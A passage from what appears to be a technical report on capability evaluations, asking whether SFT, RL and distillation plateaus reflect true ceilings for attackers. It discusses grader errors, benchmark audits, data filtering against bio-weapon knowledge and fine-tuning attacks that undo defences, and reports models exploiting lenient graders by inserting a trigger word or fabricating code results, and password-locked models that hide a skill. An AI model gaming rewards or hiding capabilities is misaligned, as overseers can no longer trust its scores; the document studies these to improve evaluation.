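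Some tasks are hard for every model, and strong models make similar mistakes even without a known link. So the evaluator needs to measure, before and after training, how often the student gives the same wrong answers as the teacher and as a model that played no part in the training. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses other models to estimate how attractive each question's wrong answers are, and counts only agreement beyond what that attractiveness would predict. If the student's agreement rose only with the teacher, that would suggest the training data was the cause, but it would not show how much better the student could do with a different teacher.

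Scores that keep rising as the tasks become more varied are stronger evidence, because they show directly that the models could still improve. *EnvFactory* (2026) trained three small models with SFT and then RL in 50, 75 and 85 simulated environments for using software tools. Scores rose at each step. The last gain was smaller, but it came from adding only 10 environments, compared with 25 in the step before, so it doesn't necessarily mean that added variety was becoming less effective.

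A gain from more varied problems may come from extra practice unless the amount of training is kept the same. In *Forge*, training on ten kinds of puzzle gave a slightly higher average on unrelated tests than training on three kinds (53.6 compared with 53.0), with less than a third as much data for each kind. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation* (2026) found that training on 20,000 artificial problems of four kinds gave a higher pass@10 in programming than training on 25,000 real contest problems. The two sets differed in source as well as variety, so either could explain the gain.

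A flat curve is evidence only about the kind of variety that was added. In the robotics study, adding scenes with the same object did little to improve performance on new objects, but training on eight objects raised one of the two methods above the untrained system. Likewise, if doubling the number of web applications in the exercises leaves the intrusion score at 42 per cent, exercises on routers might still raise it.

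## Shared rewards, graders and test conditions

In the lineage table for the computer intrusion example, one test program checks the answers in all three runs. It supplies the RL reward and filters the demonstrations and teacher answers, and the evaluator may also use it to score the trained models. In that case, if the program accepts only the route into the target computer that the exercise's author intended, all three runs steer the model away from other routes, and the final test gives no credit for them.

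### The arithmetic of wrong rejections and broken tasks

Let s be the share of a model's answers that are correct, f the share of correct answers that the grader rejects, and g the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The measured score is

m = s(1 − f) + (1 − s)g.

If a grader rejects 30 per cent of correct answers and accepts no wrong ones, a model with a true accuracy of 70 per cent scores 0.7 × 0.7 = 49 per cent. By the same formula, the 42 per cent score in the intrusion example could reflect a true accuracy of 60 per cent.

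Broken tasks cap every method's score. If 30 per cent of the tasks are impossible to pass, no method can score above 70 per cent, however good the model is.

Recording which tasks each model passes and fails helps to distinguish these faults. Suppose three models are each evaluated on 200 tasks. In the first two columns below, all three models always answer the same 140 tasks correctly and never solve the other 60. The grader either rejects 30 per cent of correct answers at random, or always rejects one answer format that 42 of the 140 tasks call for. In the last column, the models can solve all 200 tasks, but the tests for 60 of them reject every correct answer.

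| | Random rejection | Rejection of one format | Broken tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks each model passes in one attempt | 98 (49%) | 98 (49%) | 140 (70%) |
| Tasks that all three models pass | 48 | 98 | 140 |
| Tasks that at least one model passes | 136 | 98 | 140 |
| Tasks each model passes in ten attempts | 140 | 98 | 140 |
| Correct answers among one model's failures | 42 of 102 | 42 of 102 | 60 of 60 |

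With random rejection, the models pass different tasks, and a few more attempts recover nearly all the tasks they lost. The other two faults make every model fail the same tasks, however many attempts it gets. A real capability ceiling would produce the same pattern of passes and failures, so distinguishing it from these two faults requires examining the content of the failed answers.

Real grading errors are often persistent. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) quotes an earlier study's statement that "real verifiers have asymmetric errors and persistent biases" (a verifier is a grader that supplies the reward in RL). *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a correlation of 0.53 between a grader's failures on eight answers to the same problem, although the problem's difficulty may explain part of the correlation.

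### How often graders reject correct answers

Most RL for mathematics uses a rule-based grader, which extracts the final answer and compares it with a reference. According to Gupta and Joshi, such graders accept 86 to 93 per cent of correct answers in mathematics on average, but only 35 to 58 per cent on general science questions. The acceptance rate also depends on the grader's settings. Four configurations of widely used graders accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 per cent of answers that were exact mathematical equivalents of the reference.

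*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) compares two graders on 500 answers. The rule-based grader rejected 52 correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, which made the score 10.4 points too low. In one case it rejected 0.028672 because the reference was 448/15625, the same number written as a fraction. The language-model grader rejected 81 correct answers but accepted 168 wrong ones, which made the score 17.4 points too high. Replacing a strict grader with a language model may therefore turn an underestimate into an overestimate.

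Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, studied a rule-based grader on a collection of over 250,000 mathematics problems. It rejected 226,000 of a model's answers, and 38.5 per cent of these were correct. The researchers counted an answer as correct only if two language models agreed that it was, and a manual check of 200 such answers found one mistake. The main causes were differences in language, formatting and notation, such as an interval written as an inequality. (The figure is a share of the rejected answers. The model wrote about a million answers in all, so the grader probably rejected roughly a tenth of the correct ones.)

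The same grader then supplied the reward in an RL run on 5,000 difficult problems, with eight attempts at each. The grader wrongly rejected about 20 per cent of the attempts. Early in training, half the problems seemed to have no correct attempt, but the true share was 35 per cent. The model had therefore already found a correct answer to 30 per cent of the problems that seemed to have none, but training did not reinforce it.

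These losses may be worst on the hardest tasks, where an evaluator most needs to find headroom. Gupta and Joshi cite a grader that worked without reference answers and rejected 49 per cent of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6 per cent for the easiest. Used as a filter, it would discard about half of the correct demonstrations for that hardest quarter.

### What wrong rejections do to training

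A wrong rejection costs the final test a point every time. In RL it may only slow the model down. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) summarises a grader by the share of correct answers it accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts, which in the notation above is

J = 1 − f − g.

If J is positive, random errors mostly delay learning. If J is zero or negative, more computing power will not help and may make the model worse. The grader that rejects 30 per cent of correct answers has a J of 0.7, so RL should still work, but a run with a fixed budget may end before the model catches up.

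Experiments partly agree. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B scored 72 per cent on a mathematics test after training with the rewards reversed for 40 per cent of questions, compared with 76 per cent with the rewards unchanged. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30 per cent were reversed, although J was still positive. The evidence is also narrow, because 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family. The survey found no training studies of graders for agents working on long tasks, such as computer intrusion.

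When the same grader supplies both the reward and the test score, the score may not reflect an improvement in training. Xu and colleagues repeated RL with a small language model that rechecked every answer the rule-based grader had rejected. On 250 hard-to-check questions, scored by a language model, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 58.6 to 68.7 per cent. On three standard tests, scored by the original rule-based grader, its scores changed by +1.0, −1.2 and +0.8 points. The questions differed as well as the grader, and the gain is probably larger than usual because the training set consisted of problems on which correct answers had already been rejected. Still, an evaluator using only the standard tests would have seen almost no room for improvement.

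### Rewarded shortcuts

A grader that accepts wrong answers can stop training altogether if the model learns to trigger the error. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted such errors in a grader for sums with decimals, so they always knew the model's true accuracy.

In one experiment, Gupta and Joshi used a grader that accepted any answer containing a chosen word. They report that true accuracy reached 85.6 per cent with a correct grader, levelled off at 64.3 per cent when the word was "Certainly", and fell to 0.6 per cent when it was "python". With "Certainly", the model added the word to mostly sound reasoning, and training stalled because nearly every attempt earned the full reward. With "python", the model switched to writing code that it could not run and made up the result.

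Wrong rejections did less damage in these experiments because the model could often learn to avoid them. When the grader rejected every correct answer in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and still improved. But Egashira and colleagues point out that a model cannot avoid rejection when the grader rejects everything in one domain, so its performance there will at best level off.

The grader's error rate before training predicted the outcome poorly. Accepting near misses on only one side of the right answer produced fewer errors at the start than accepting them on both sides, but did more harm. Plateaus were fairly easy to repair, because using a correct grader for one training step in ten removed most of the damage.

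A shortcut that earns reward in reinforcement learning can also affect SFT and distillation if the filter on their training data accepts wrong answers that contain the trigger. A test with the same loophole will then make all three models look better than they are, but a stricter test may show all three stuck at a level that better rewards and cleaner data would have raised.

### No credit for partial progress

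A pass/fail grader can hide steady improvement on long tasks. If a task has ten steps and the model completes each one with probability q, independently of the others, it passes with probability q¹⁰. Raising q from 0.5 to 0.7 is a large improvement, but the pass rate only goes from 0.1 to 2.8 per cent. On a test of 50 tasks, the evaluator would probably see no passes before training and one or two afterwards.

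The same grader would give RL almost nothing to reinforce, and it would remove nearly all the model's partial solutions from any demonstrations built from its attempts. Partial credit can get training started, as in the RL programming experiment described earlier, but it can also create shortcuts to reward. Gupta and Joshi cite studies in which models learned to exploit graders that scored individual reasoning steps. They also cite one that avoided the problem by using such a grader only when every attempt had failed.

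In the final test, the evaluator can record how many steps each model completes and leave that count out of the reward. If the three models pass the same small number of tasks but complete more steps as training continues, they have not reached a ceiling.

### Audits of well-known benchmarks

These faults also occur in benchmarks that experts have checked carefully. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 software problems from open-source Python projects and uses hidden tests to check whether a model's code change fixes each one. After the best score rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark.

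OpenAI audited 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in at least 59.4 per cent, or about 82 problems. That rate does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited only problems that models often failed. The 82 flawed problems make up about 16 per cent of the benchmark's 500. If no model could pass those 82 and all the others were sound, the highest possible score would be about 84 per cent, three points above the best result at the time.

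In 35.5 per cent of the audited problems, the tests enforced details that a correct solution did not need. One set, for example, required a function called `get_annotation`, a name not in the problem description. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for requirements that were not in the description. One description covered a single fault in a function, while the tests covered three.

Models can sometimes pass broken tasks. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them drew on the software's release notes. A model that has seen the published solution can guess what a badly written test checks for.

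OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated review of the 731 public tasks flagged 286 as suspect. On closer examination, AI agents and a researcher classed 200 tasks (27.4 per cent) as broken, while software engineers classed 249 (34.1 per cent) as broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent are broken overall. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a separate audit of the full set that found 15 to 24 per cent of the tasks unsolvable.

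The best models had nevertheless scored 80.3 per cent on SWE-bench Pro, above the 70 per cent maximum that would apply if 30 per cent of the tasks were impossible. This is partly because some of the broken tasks are too easy. The engineers judged the main fault in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark to be weak tests that accept incomplete solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. An evaluator therefore needs to know whether each broken task raises or lowers scores before correcting for it.

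FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI, had errors of a different kind. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version, released on 12 June, addressed errors in 42 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. The news aggregator Backlist relays in *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* that scores rose while the ranking of the models stayed broadly similar, as one would expect if the faulty test had lowered every model's score.

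An error in a question or its answer key can make good models agree on an answer that is marked wrong. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports a mistake in the wording of one public problem. Several models had answered 281718171540, which was correct for the problem as written but was not what the problem's author intended.

### Time limits, token budgets and tools

A scaffold can also limit every fine-tuning method to the same maximum score. The FrontierMath settings include several limits that fine-tuning cannot change. A model has at most 1,000,000 input and output tokens for each problem, and must submit an answer once it has used 660,000. Each piece of Python code can run for up to 30 seconds and cannot use variables from an earlier run. A model that submits no answer scores zero.

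A more capable model may work within a test's time limit, for example by replacing a slow search with a faster algorithm. But an attacker can allow more time. Unless the stated budget includes the time limit, any tasks the model fails because of it count as headroom.

Small tool faults add up over a long task. If a tool fails once in every 100 calls and the model cannot recover, a task with 50 calls has a 61 per cent chance (0.99⁵⁰) of reaching the end. OpenAI notes that some tests in the original SWE-bench could also fail merely because of the operating system or Python version.

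Epoch AI ran into such a fault when it evaluated GPT-5.2 Pro. Its scaffold had timeout issues, so staff entered the problems by hand on the ChatGPT website. *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that the model scored 31 per cent on the hardest problems, compared with a previous record of 19 per cent. Counting the timeouts as failures could have hidden some of that improvement.

Changing the scaffold doesn't always change the score. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved 13 per cent of the problems both on the website and in Epoch's scaffold. It solved partly different problems in the two runs, 17 per cent in total, but a second run in the same scaffold might have added as many.

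Limits on answer length are harder to detect after RL. If training gives no reward for unfinished answers, the model may learn to use shorter methods. Few answers will then be cut off, even though the limit still keeps the model from trying longer, better methods. The evaluator should therefore check for cut-off answers in the base model and early checkpoints as well as the final model.

### Reading the failed answers

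The first check for all these faults is to read a sample of failed answers, as in the earlier comparison of failures. Here the sample should also include some answers that passed, because shortcuts appear there. The reader needs to know the subject and should judge each answer without knowing the grader's verdict. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, OpenAI's engineers formed their own view from the problem, the tests and the reference solution before they saw the automated analysis.

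| Cause | Sign in the scores or logs | What the reader finds |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rejects correct answers | Failures cluster by answer format, or vary from one attempt to the next | Correct answers in an unexpected form |
| The grader rewards a shortcut | The training reward nears its maximum while a stricter test stays flat | Passed answers that share a phrase or trick and do not solve the task |
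| The grader ignores partial progress | Scores on long tasks stay near zero | Later checkpoints get further before they fail |
| Broken tasks | Every model fails the same tasks, including strong models from elsewhere | Sound solutions that miss a requirement nobody stated, or one shared answer that differs from the key |
| Time or token limit | Many failures end exactly at the limit | Good plans left unfinished |
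| Tool errors | Failures increase with the number of tool calls | Error messages and repeated calls |

A modest sample can be enough to estimate how many correct answers the grader rejects. In the intrusion example, each model fails 58 per cent of the tasks. If the reader examines 50 randomly chosen failures and finds no correct answers, the true share of correct answers among all failures is probably below 6 per cent, so wrong rejections can account for at most about 3.5 points. If 15 of the 50 are correct, the best estimate of the true score rises from 42 to about 59 per cent, with a plausible range of roughly 53 to 67. The evaluator should then repair the grader and repeat the training, because correcting the test score does not teach the models what they failed to learn.

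Running the reference solution through the grader also helps, because a task is broken if its own solution fails. This check is especially important when a language model wrote the tests. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which 61.9 per cent of model-written repairs to a set of tests were defective and rejected the reference solution.

Human review can also miss faults. Three experts examined each candidate problem for SWE-bench Verified to remove unfair tests, but the later audit still found many. The experts had no failed attempts from much stronger models to read. An evaluator who has just finished three fine-tuning runs has such attempts, and should start with the tasks that all three models failed.

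## Limits set by the common base model

Even after an evaluator has repaired the grader and widened the training tasks, the three runs may stop at the same score because of a limit in their common base model. Most such limits come from pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text from a huge collection. The model may never have read the facts a task depends on, or it may lack one of the skills the task requires. It may also produce correct answers so rarely that it never produces one during training.

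A model that rarely produces a correct answer can score about the same as one that lacks the skill entirely. Suppose an intrusion has five steps, and the model completes each of the first four 90 per cent of the time. If it also completes the fifth 90 per cent of the time, it succeeds in 59 per cent of attempts. If it completes the fifth only once in a thousand tries, it succeeds in about 0.07 per cent. In RL with 16 attempts per task, only about one group in a hundred would then contain a success, so the whole task would seem out of reach. But training the model on the fifth step alone until it succeeds one time in five would raise its success rate on the whole task to 13 per cent.

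Whether a limit set by the base model is a ceiling depends on what an attacker can add to the model. Some attackers can only fine-tune on a modest set of examples or tasks. Others can continue pretraining on large amounts of further text about the field. Attackers can also add retrieval, which lets the model look up documents while it works.

### Missing knowledge

The clearest evidence on missing knowledge comes from models whose training data researchers deliberately filtered. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. For some of the models, they first removed biology text that could help someone make a weapon. Their stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8 per cent of the main training set.

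The researchers tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of expert-written questions about facts related to biological weapons but harmless in themselves. The model trained on unfiltered text scored 50 per cent. The models trained on filtered text did no better than chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, and the researchers observed no loss of unrelated abilities.

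O'Brien and colleagues then simulated an attack by fine-tuning the filtered models on 24,453 documents about the missing subjects. They made two passes through the documents, totalling 305 million tokens and about 10,000 training steps. The filtered models remained substantially resistant throughout, whereas attackers can undo most earlier defences, which developers apply after pretraining, within several hundred steps.

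Further training on unrelated text distinguished hidden knowledge from missing knowledge. Circuit breaking, an earlier defence, trains a model to scramble its internal activity when it processes harmful material. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia text quickly undid this defence, even though the text taught the model nothing about weapons. The same fine-tuning did not change the filtered models' scores. If a score in a dangerous field jumps after irrelevant training, the base model probably already had the knowledge.

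The study did not try RL or distillation on the filtered models, but both would probably have stalled too. A model can't work out from its own attempts which mutations a particular experiment found. Tang and Yang's experiments also showed that the usual form of on-policy distillation passes on new facts poorly. A gap in the pretraining data could therefore make the results of all three methods agree, as in the earlier virology example.

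For a small attacker, that gap may be a real ceiling. Each attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, which comes to about $170 at five dollars per processor-hour. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with perhaps seven figures to spend. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many and that running a few thousand more would cost little. They expect good training text to be harder to obtain, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. No one yet knows how much text an attacker would need to restore the missing knowledge.

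Retrieval changed the result with much less effort. The researchers had another model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then tested the filtered models with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well with the abstract. Models that had also undergone circuit breaking resisted using it, but none of the defences withstood fine-tuning combined with the abstract.

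These questions were made easy enough for someone without expertise to find the answer in the abstract. The test shows that the filtered models could read and use a fact, but not that they could find the right papers or carry out a long procedure from them. O'Brien and colleagues also note that a person with the same search tool could read the documents directly, so the model might add little. Still, if an evaluator's scaffold has no search tool, the measured ceiling applies only to attackers without one.

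Multiple-choice scores can also rise without any new knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46 per cent on WMDP-Bio, compared with 25 per cent for random choice. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned filtered models on biology documents deliberately filled with errors, and the scores often went up. They suspect that the false documents made the models better at exploiting patterns in the questions. Three fine-tuning runs that agree at 46 per cent on such a test may have learned the same shortcut. For this reason, the researchers also used a version without visible options.

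The findings may not carry over to every dangerous field. Filtering out toxic text has not made models similarly resistant to fine-tuning, and O'Brien and colleagues speculate that filtering works best for precise facts that appear in few documents. Much of the skill in computer intrusion is ordinary programming, which a developer would probably want to keep. An outside evaluator may also not know what was left out of the base model's training data. Several developers, including OpenAI for gpt-oss, have said that they filter pretraining data, but O'Brien and colleagues found none that had explained precisely what it removed or how it checked the result.

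### Does RL only bring out answers the model already had?

Researchers disagree about whether RL with verifiable rewards can take a model beyond what its base model could already do. In this kind of RL, which is common in mathematics and programming, a program checks each answer. If RL only makes the base model's existing solutions more frequent, an evaluator could estimate the limit of RL by giving the base model many attempts.

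Yue, Chen and colleagues argue for this view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared base models with RL-trained versions on mathematics, programming and problems with images, allowing up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The RL models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its RL version by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

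The researchers also followed one model, Qwen2.5-7B, through a longer GRPO run. The scores below are percentages of 821 competition problems that they kept out of training.

| Model | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| After 150 steps | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| After 300 steps | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| After 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Accuracy nearly tripled, while the share of problems the model could solve at all fell by about 5 percentage points. Yue and colleagues' explanation is that RL trains on the model's own attempts, so it rewards the kinds of solution that pretraining made likely, and the model stops producing others.

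One objection is that a weak model given many attempts has more chances to guess correctly. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 blind guesses would include the right one 64 per cent of the time. The researchers therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solved problems. In a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had solved 25 such problems and reasoned correctly at least once on 24 of them, while the RL model had done so on 23 of its 25. The pattern also held after they removed AIME problems that the model could sometimes guess, and in programming, where guessing rarely passes all the tests.

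Their other evidence is weaker. They found that the base model gave a high probability to the RL model's answers, which suggests that it could have written them itself, but they checked only two problems. The claim that RL narrows what a model can solve also doesn't hold in every comparison. When they compared six RL algorithms on the same 821 problems, three of the trained models solved slightly more than the base model at 256 attempts and three solved slightly fewer. On MATH500, an easier test, all six were slightly ahead. RL left the range of solvable problems about the same in these shorter runs and clearly narrowed it with longer training.

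With one attempt at each problem, the models trained with the six algorithms all scored between 23.8 and 28.1 per cent, but the untrained model could solve 69 per cent of the problems within 256 attempts. An evaluator might therefore have mistaken the agreement among the trained models for a ceiling. An attacker who can check answers automatically could use the extra attempts without any training, but someone following instructions for a laboratory procedure usually can't try 256 versions.

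### Longer runs and combined skills

The opposing view is that these experiments used too little RL, or the wrong tasks. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) cites work on both points. ProRL, a prolonged RL method, improved performance on artificial reasoning tasks that the base models had done badly on. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan and colleagues trained models to combine functions and found that RL let them handle new combinations that the base model could not.

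The length of a run can matter. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an RL run in which the model at first almost never used the word "wait" to reconsider its reasoning. It did so occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and often after step 8,000. Stopping the run after a few thousand steps would have hidden this change. The behaviour may not have been new, however, because Yue and colleagues cite several studies that found such reflection in base models before any RL.

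*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* argues for the second point. It reports theoretical and experimental support for the idea that RL can improve the separate parts of a problem, which the model sometimes solves, until the model can complete a chain of reasoning it never produced before. In the five-step example above, practice on one step made the whole task solvable in this way.

Zhang and colleagues tried to resolve the dispute by controlling all of the training data. They trained small models (100 million parameters) on 10 billion tokens of artificial arithmetic problems that each needed 2 to 10 operations. They then applied GRPO to problems from one of four difficulty ranges. To rule out lucky guesses, they counted a problem as solved only if every intermediate step was right.

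On problems with 2 to 10 operations, which pretraining had covered, RL raised accuracy with one attempt but never with 128 attempts (pass@128). This matches Yue and colleagues' results. On longer problems, RL raised pass@128 if the training problems had 11 to 14 operations, just beyond what the model had learned. The benefit extended to problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved. The largest reported gain in pass@128 was 42 per cent, and the gains disappeared when the training problems were too easy or too hard.

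The researchers conclude that the two sides studied different parts of the same range. Tests of mathematics and programming use material that pretraining covers heavily, so RL can add little there beyond reliability, while artificial tasks leave more room for improvement. The researchers suggest choosing training tasks that the model fails on a single attempt but solves at least once in many attempts, and updating the selection as the model improves.

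A second experiment tested how much pretraining data the model needed from a setting before RL could improve its reasoning there. The pretraining data included problems of up to 20 operations in one setting, such as a zoo, but any problems in a second setting, such as a school, had only two. RL then covered both settings equally. When the second setting made up 0 or 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data, RL could not extend the longer reasoning to it. When it made up 1 per cent, RL could, even for problems with 20 operations.

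The experiment is well controlled, but its models are tiny and can do only arithmetic, so its 1 per cent threshold can't be assumed to hold for virology. It also tested only RL, not supervised or distillation fine-tuning. For an evaluator, it mainly shows that the same algorithm on the same model can hit a ceiling or get past it, depending on how the training tasks compare with what the model can already do.

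### The state of the dispute in 2026

Later studies disagree mainly about how much help RL needs before it can combine skills. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of problems so that solving the second required the answer to the first. Models trained on these pairs became much better at chains of three problems, measured by average accuracy over eight attempts.

| Model size | RL on single problems | RL on pairs |
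|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40.3 | 69.4 |
| 8 billion | 46.4 | 73.7 |
| 14 billion | 70.1 | 80.4 |
| 30 billion | 58.5 | 78.4 |

An evaluator who had trained only on single problems would have underestimated the 4-billion-parameter model by at least 29 points. But these figures don't show whether RL created an ability, because average accuracy could also rise if the models became more reliable at chains they could already solve occasionally.

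*OMEGA* (2025) found much less transfer. Models trained with RL on two mathematical skills separately often solved more than 69 per cent of problems that needed one of them, but almost always failed when a problem needed both. Accuracy stayed near zero in most settings when a problem needed a new kind of strategy. The training in *OMEGA* deliberately excluded problems that required both skills, while the models in *Composition-RL* had practised joining problems together.

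*Select and Improve* (2026) tested this difference directly, using chains of algebra problems in which each answer feeds into the next problem. When the earlier SFT data included some two-part chains, RL greatly improved performance on chains of three to five parts. When the data included only single problems, RL brought no improvement, although the model had each separate skill. The paper notes that this result is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' finding and suggests that some practice at combining skills may be essential.

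Even when RL extends to new combinations, it may not extend to all of them. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied countdown, the number puzzle also used by Cetin and colleagues. RL-trained models learned to use more numbers than in training and to build expressions with unfamiliar structures. But they stayed weak on expressions whose right-hand side contained most of the operations, such as a − (b − (c − d)), even compared with others of the same depth, a local plateau that an average score would hide.

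By mid-2026, the two sides agreed on what would count as evidence. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) says that RL has moved a model's limit if previously unsolved problems become solvable with the same large number of attempts. It accepts that standard RL seldom does this, because the hardest problems yield no reward, but argues that a curriculum, which orders tasks by difficulty, can. The programming results in *AceReason-Nemotron*, described earlier, met a similar standard.

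On balance, the evidence supports Yue and colleagues' conclusion for ordinary RL on familiar kinds of problem, but not for RL in general. An evaluator should therefore not treat the base model's pass@k as an upper bound on what an attacker could achieve. It is a lower bound for an attacker who can make k attempts and recognise success. How far RL can exceed it seems to depend on whether the model has the component skills and whether someone provides tasks of intermediate difficulty.

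### Two comparisons with distillation

RL and distillation can produce very different scores from the same base model. The developers of DeepSeek-R1 tried both on Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model. For distillation, they fine-tuned it on answers from DeepSeek-R1. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) says that the distilled Qwen models were trained on about 800,000 samples, and that the developers reported that the distilled models outperformed the smaller models they tried to train directly with RL.

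The distilled 32-billion-parameter model scored 72.6 per cent on the 2024 AIME problems, according to *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). Its teacher, DeepSeek-R1, scored 79.8 per cent. An evaluator with only the RL run would have seen the smaller model level off at a lower score and might have mistaken that score for its ceiling. Trying another RL algorithm would probably not have corrected the mistake, since the six that Yue and colleagues tested gave such similar results.

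The same developers also applied RL directly to a much larger base model, of about 660 billion parameters, and accuracy on the hardest level of the MATH problems rose from about 55 to 90 per cent. RL itself was therefore not necessarily what limited the smaller model. A plausible explanation is that the larger model produced enough good solutions on its own to learn from, while the smaller one first needed training on examples of them.

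Yue and colleagues also compared distillation with RL on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. The distilled version solved more problems than the base model however many attempts were allowed, while the RL version lost its lead over the base model as the attempts increased. They conclude that distillation adds ways of reasoning that the base model lacked. Distillation is therefore a different kind of evidence from RL, because the distilled model's higher score depends on help from a stronger model.

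For the attacker claim, help from a stronger teacher counts if the attacker can get it. DeepSeek-R1's weights are public, so anyone could use it as a teacher. In a dangerous field with no stronger public model, an attacker may have to rely on RL or human demonstrations. But a stronger teacher may appear a year after the evaluated model's release, so an evaluator who assumes that no better teacher exists should state that assumption and date it.

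The distilled score was not a limit for models of that size either. Qwen3-4B, with an eighth of the parameters, later scored 73.8 per cent on the same AIME problems. It had a different base model, so its result does not show that Qwen2.5-32B could score higher.

The comparison by Qwen3's developers is more troubling for a ceiling claim, because the RL run seemed to pass a stricter check. They made their smaller models by distilling larger ones, first off-policy and then on-policy, and also tried RL in place of the on-policy stage. Tang and Yang cite this comparison, in which only the on-policy distillation raised pass@64 on mathematics problems.

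In the RL run, accuracy with one attempt levels off, and pass@64, the share of problems the model solves within 64 attempts, is unchanged from before training. This suggests that RL has stopped finding new solutions, but another source of training data may still supply them. The distillation run shows that the base model can be improved further, so an evaluator who had run only RL would have been wrong to infer that it had reached its limit.

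### Which attackers the limit applies to

A gap left by pretraining can stop some attackers but barely slow others. The entries below are judgements based on these studies, none of which tested every combination.

| What the base model lacks | Attacker who can only fine-tune | Attacker who can continue pretraining | Attacker who can add retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Probably a ceiling if the gap is wide and the attacker has little good text | Probably not a ceiling, but the amount of text needed is unknown | Not a ceiling for facts that a document states clearly |
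| A component skill | A ceiling if nobody can demonstrate the skill or set easier tasks that teach it | Less likely to be a ceiling, since a little simple material may be enough for RL to build on | Often still a ceiling, because reading about a skill is not the same as having it |
| Correct answers that appear often enough to train on | Seldom a ceiling if demonstrations, a stronger teacher or intermediate tasks are available | Seldom a ceiling, because further text can make good answers more likely | Helpful mainly when a missing fact is what makes success rare |

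Continuing pretraining can be the better choice even for an attacker with no extra computing power. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues divided a fixed amount of computing between RL and mid-training, which continues pretraining on a narrower range of problems. Mid-training followed by RL beat RL alone by 10.8 per cent on the hardest problems. Mid-training alone, or with a little RL, did better on problems just beyond the original range. An evaluator who uses all the available computing for RL may therefore miss improvements that were possible with the same amount of computing.

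The choice of base model can have the same effect. Zhang and colleagues cite several studies in which Qwen models responded much better to RL than Llama models did. In one of them, Llama models came close to the stronger Qwen models after mid-training on structured reasoning. A plateau in the original Llama runs would have been a limit only on RL without that mid-training.

No sharp line separates fine-tuning from continued pretraining, so a claim that the model cannot exceed 42 per cent "after fine-tuning" could refer to very different amounts of training. O'Brien and colleagues' attack used about 0.06 per cent as many tokens as pretraining, while Zhang and colleagues' longest mid-training run used 10 per cent. For O'Brien and colleagues' models, 10 per cent would be 55 billion tokens, about 180 times as many as their attack used. An evaluator making such a claim should state the number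 of tokens, the source of the text, and whether the model could look things up during the test.

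## Tests that could break the agreement

Evaluators can investigate why SFT, RL and distillation all stopped at about 42 per cent on the intrusion test by changing part of the setup and checking whether the score changes. A clearly higher score within the stated budget shows that 42 per cent was not the ceiling, but an unchanged score rules out only the causes that the change would have revealed.

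The seven tests below run roughly from cheapest to most expensive, though a small version of a later test, such as giving the model a search tool, can cost less than a full version of an earlier one.

### A positive control with a planted capability

In a positive control, the evaluator knows that a capability is present and checks whether the method finds it. One way to build a control is to password-lock a copy of the base model, as Greenblatt and colleagues did, so that it hides a skill. The fine-tuning team then runs SFT, RL and distillation on the copy without the password, using the same data sources, grader and settings as the real runs, and tries to match the copy's score with the password.

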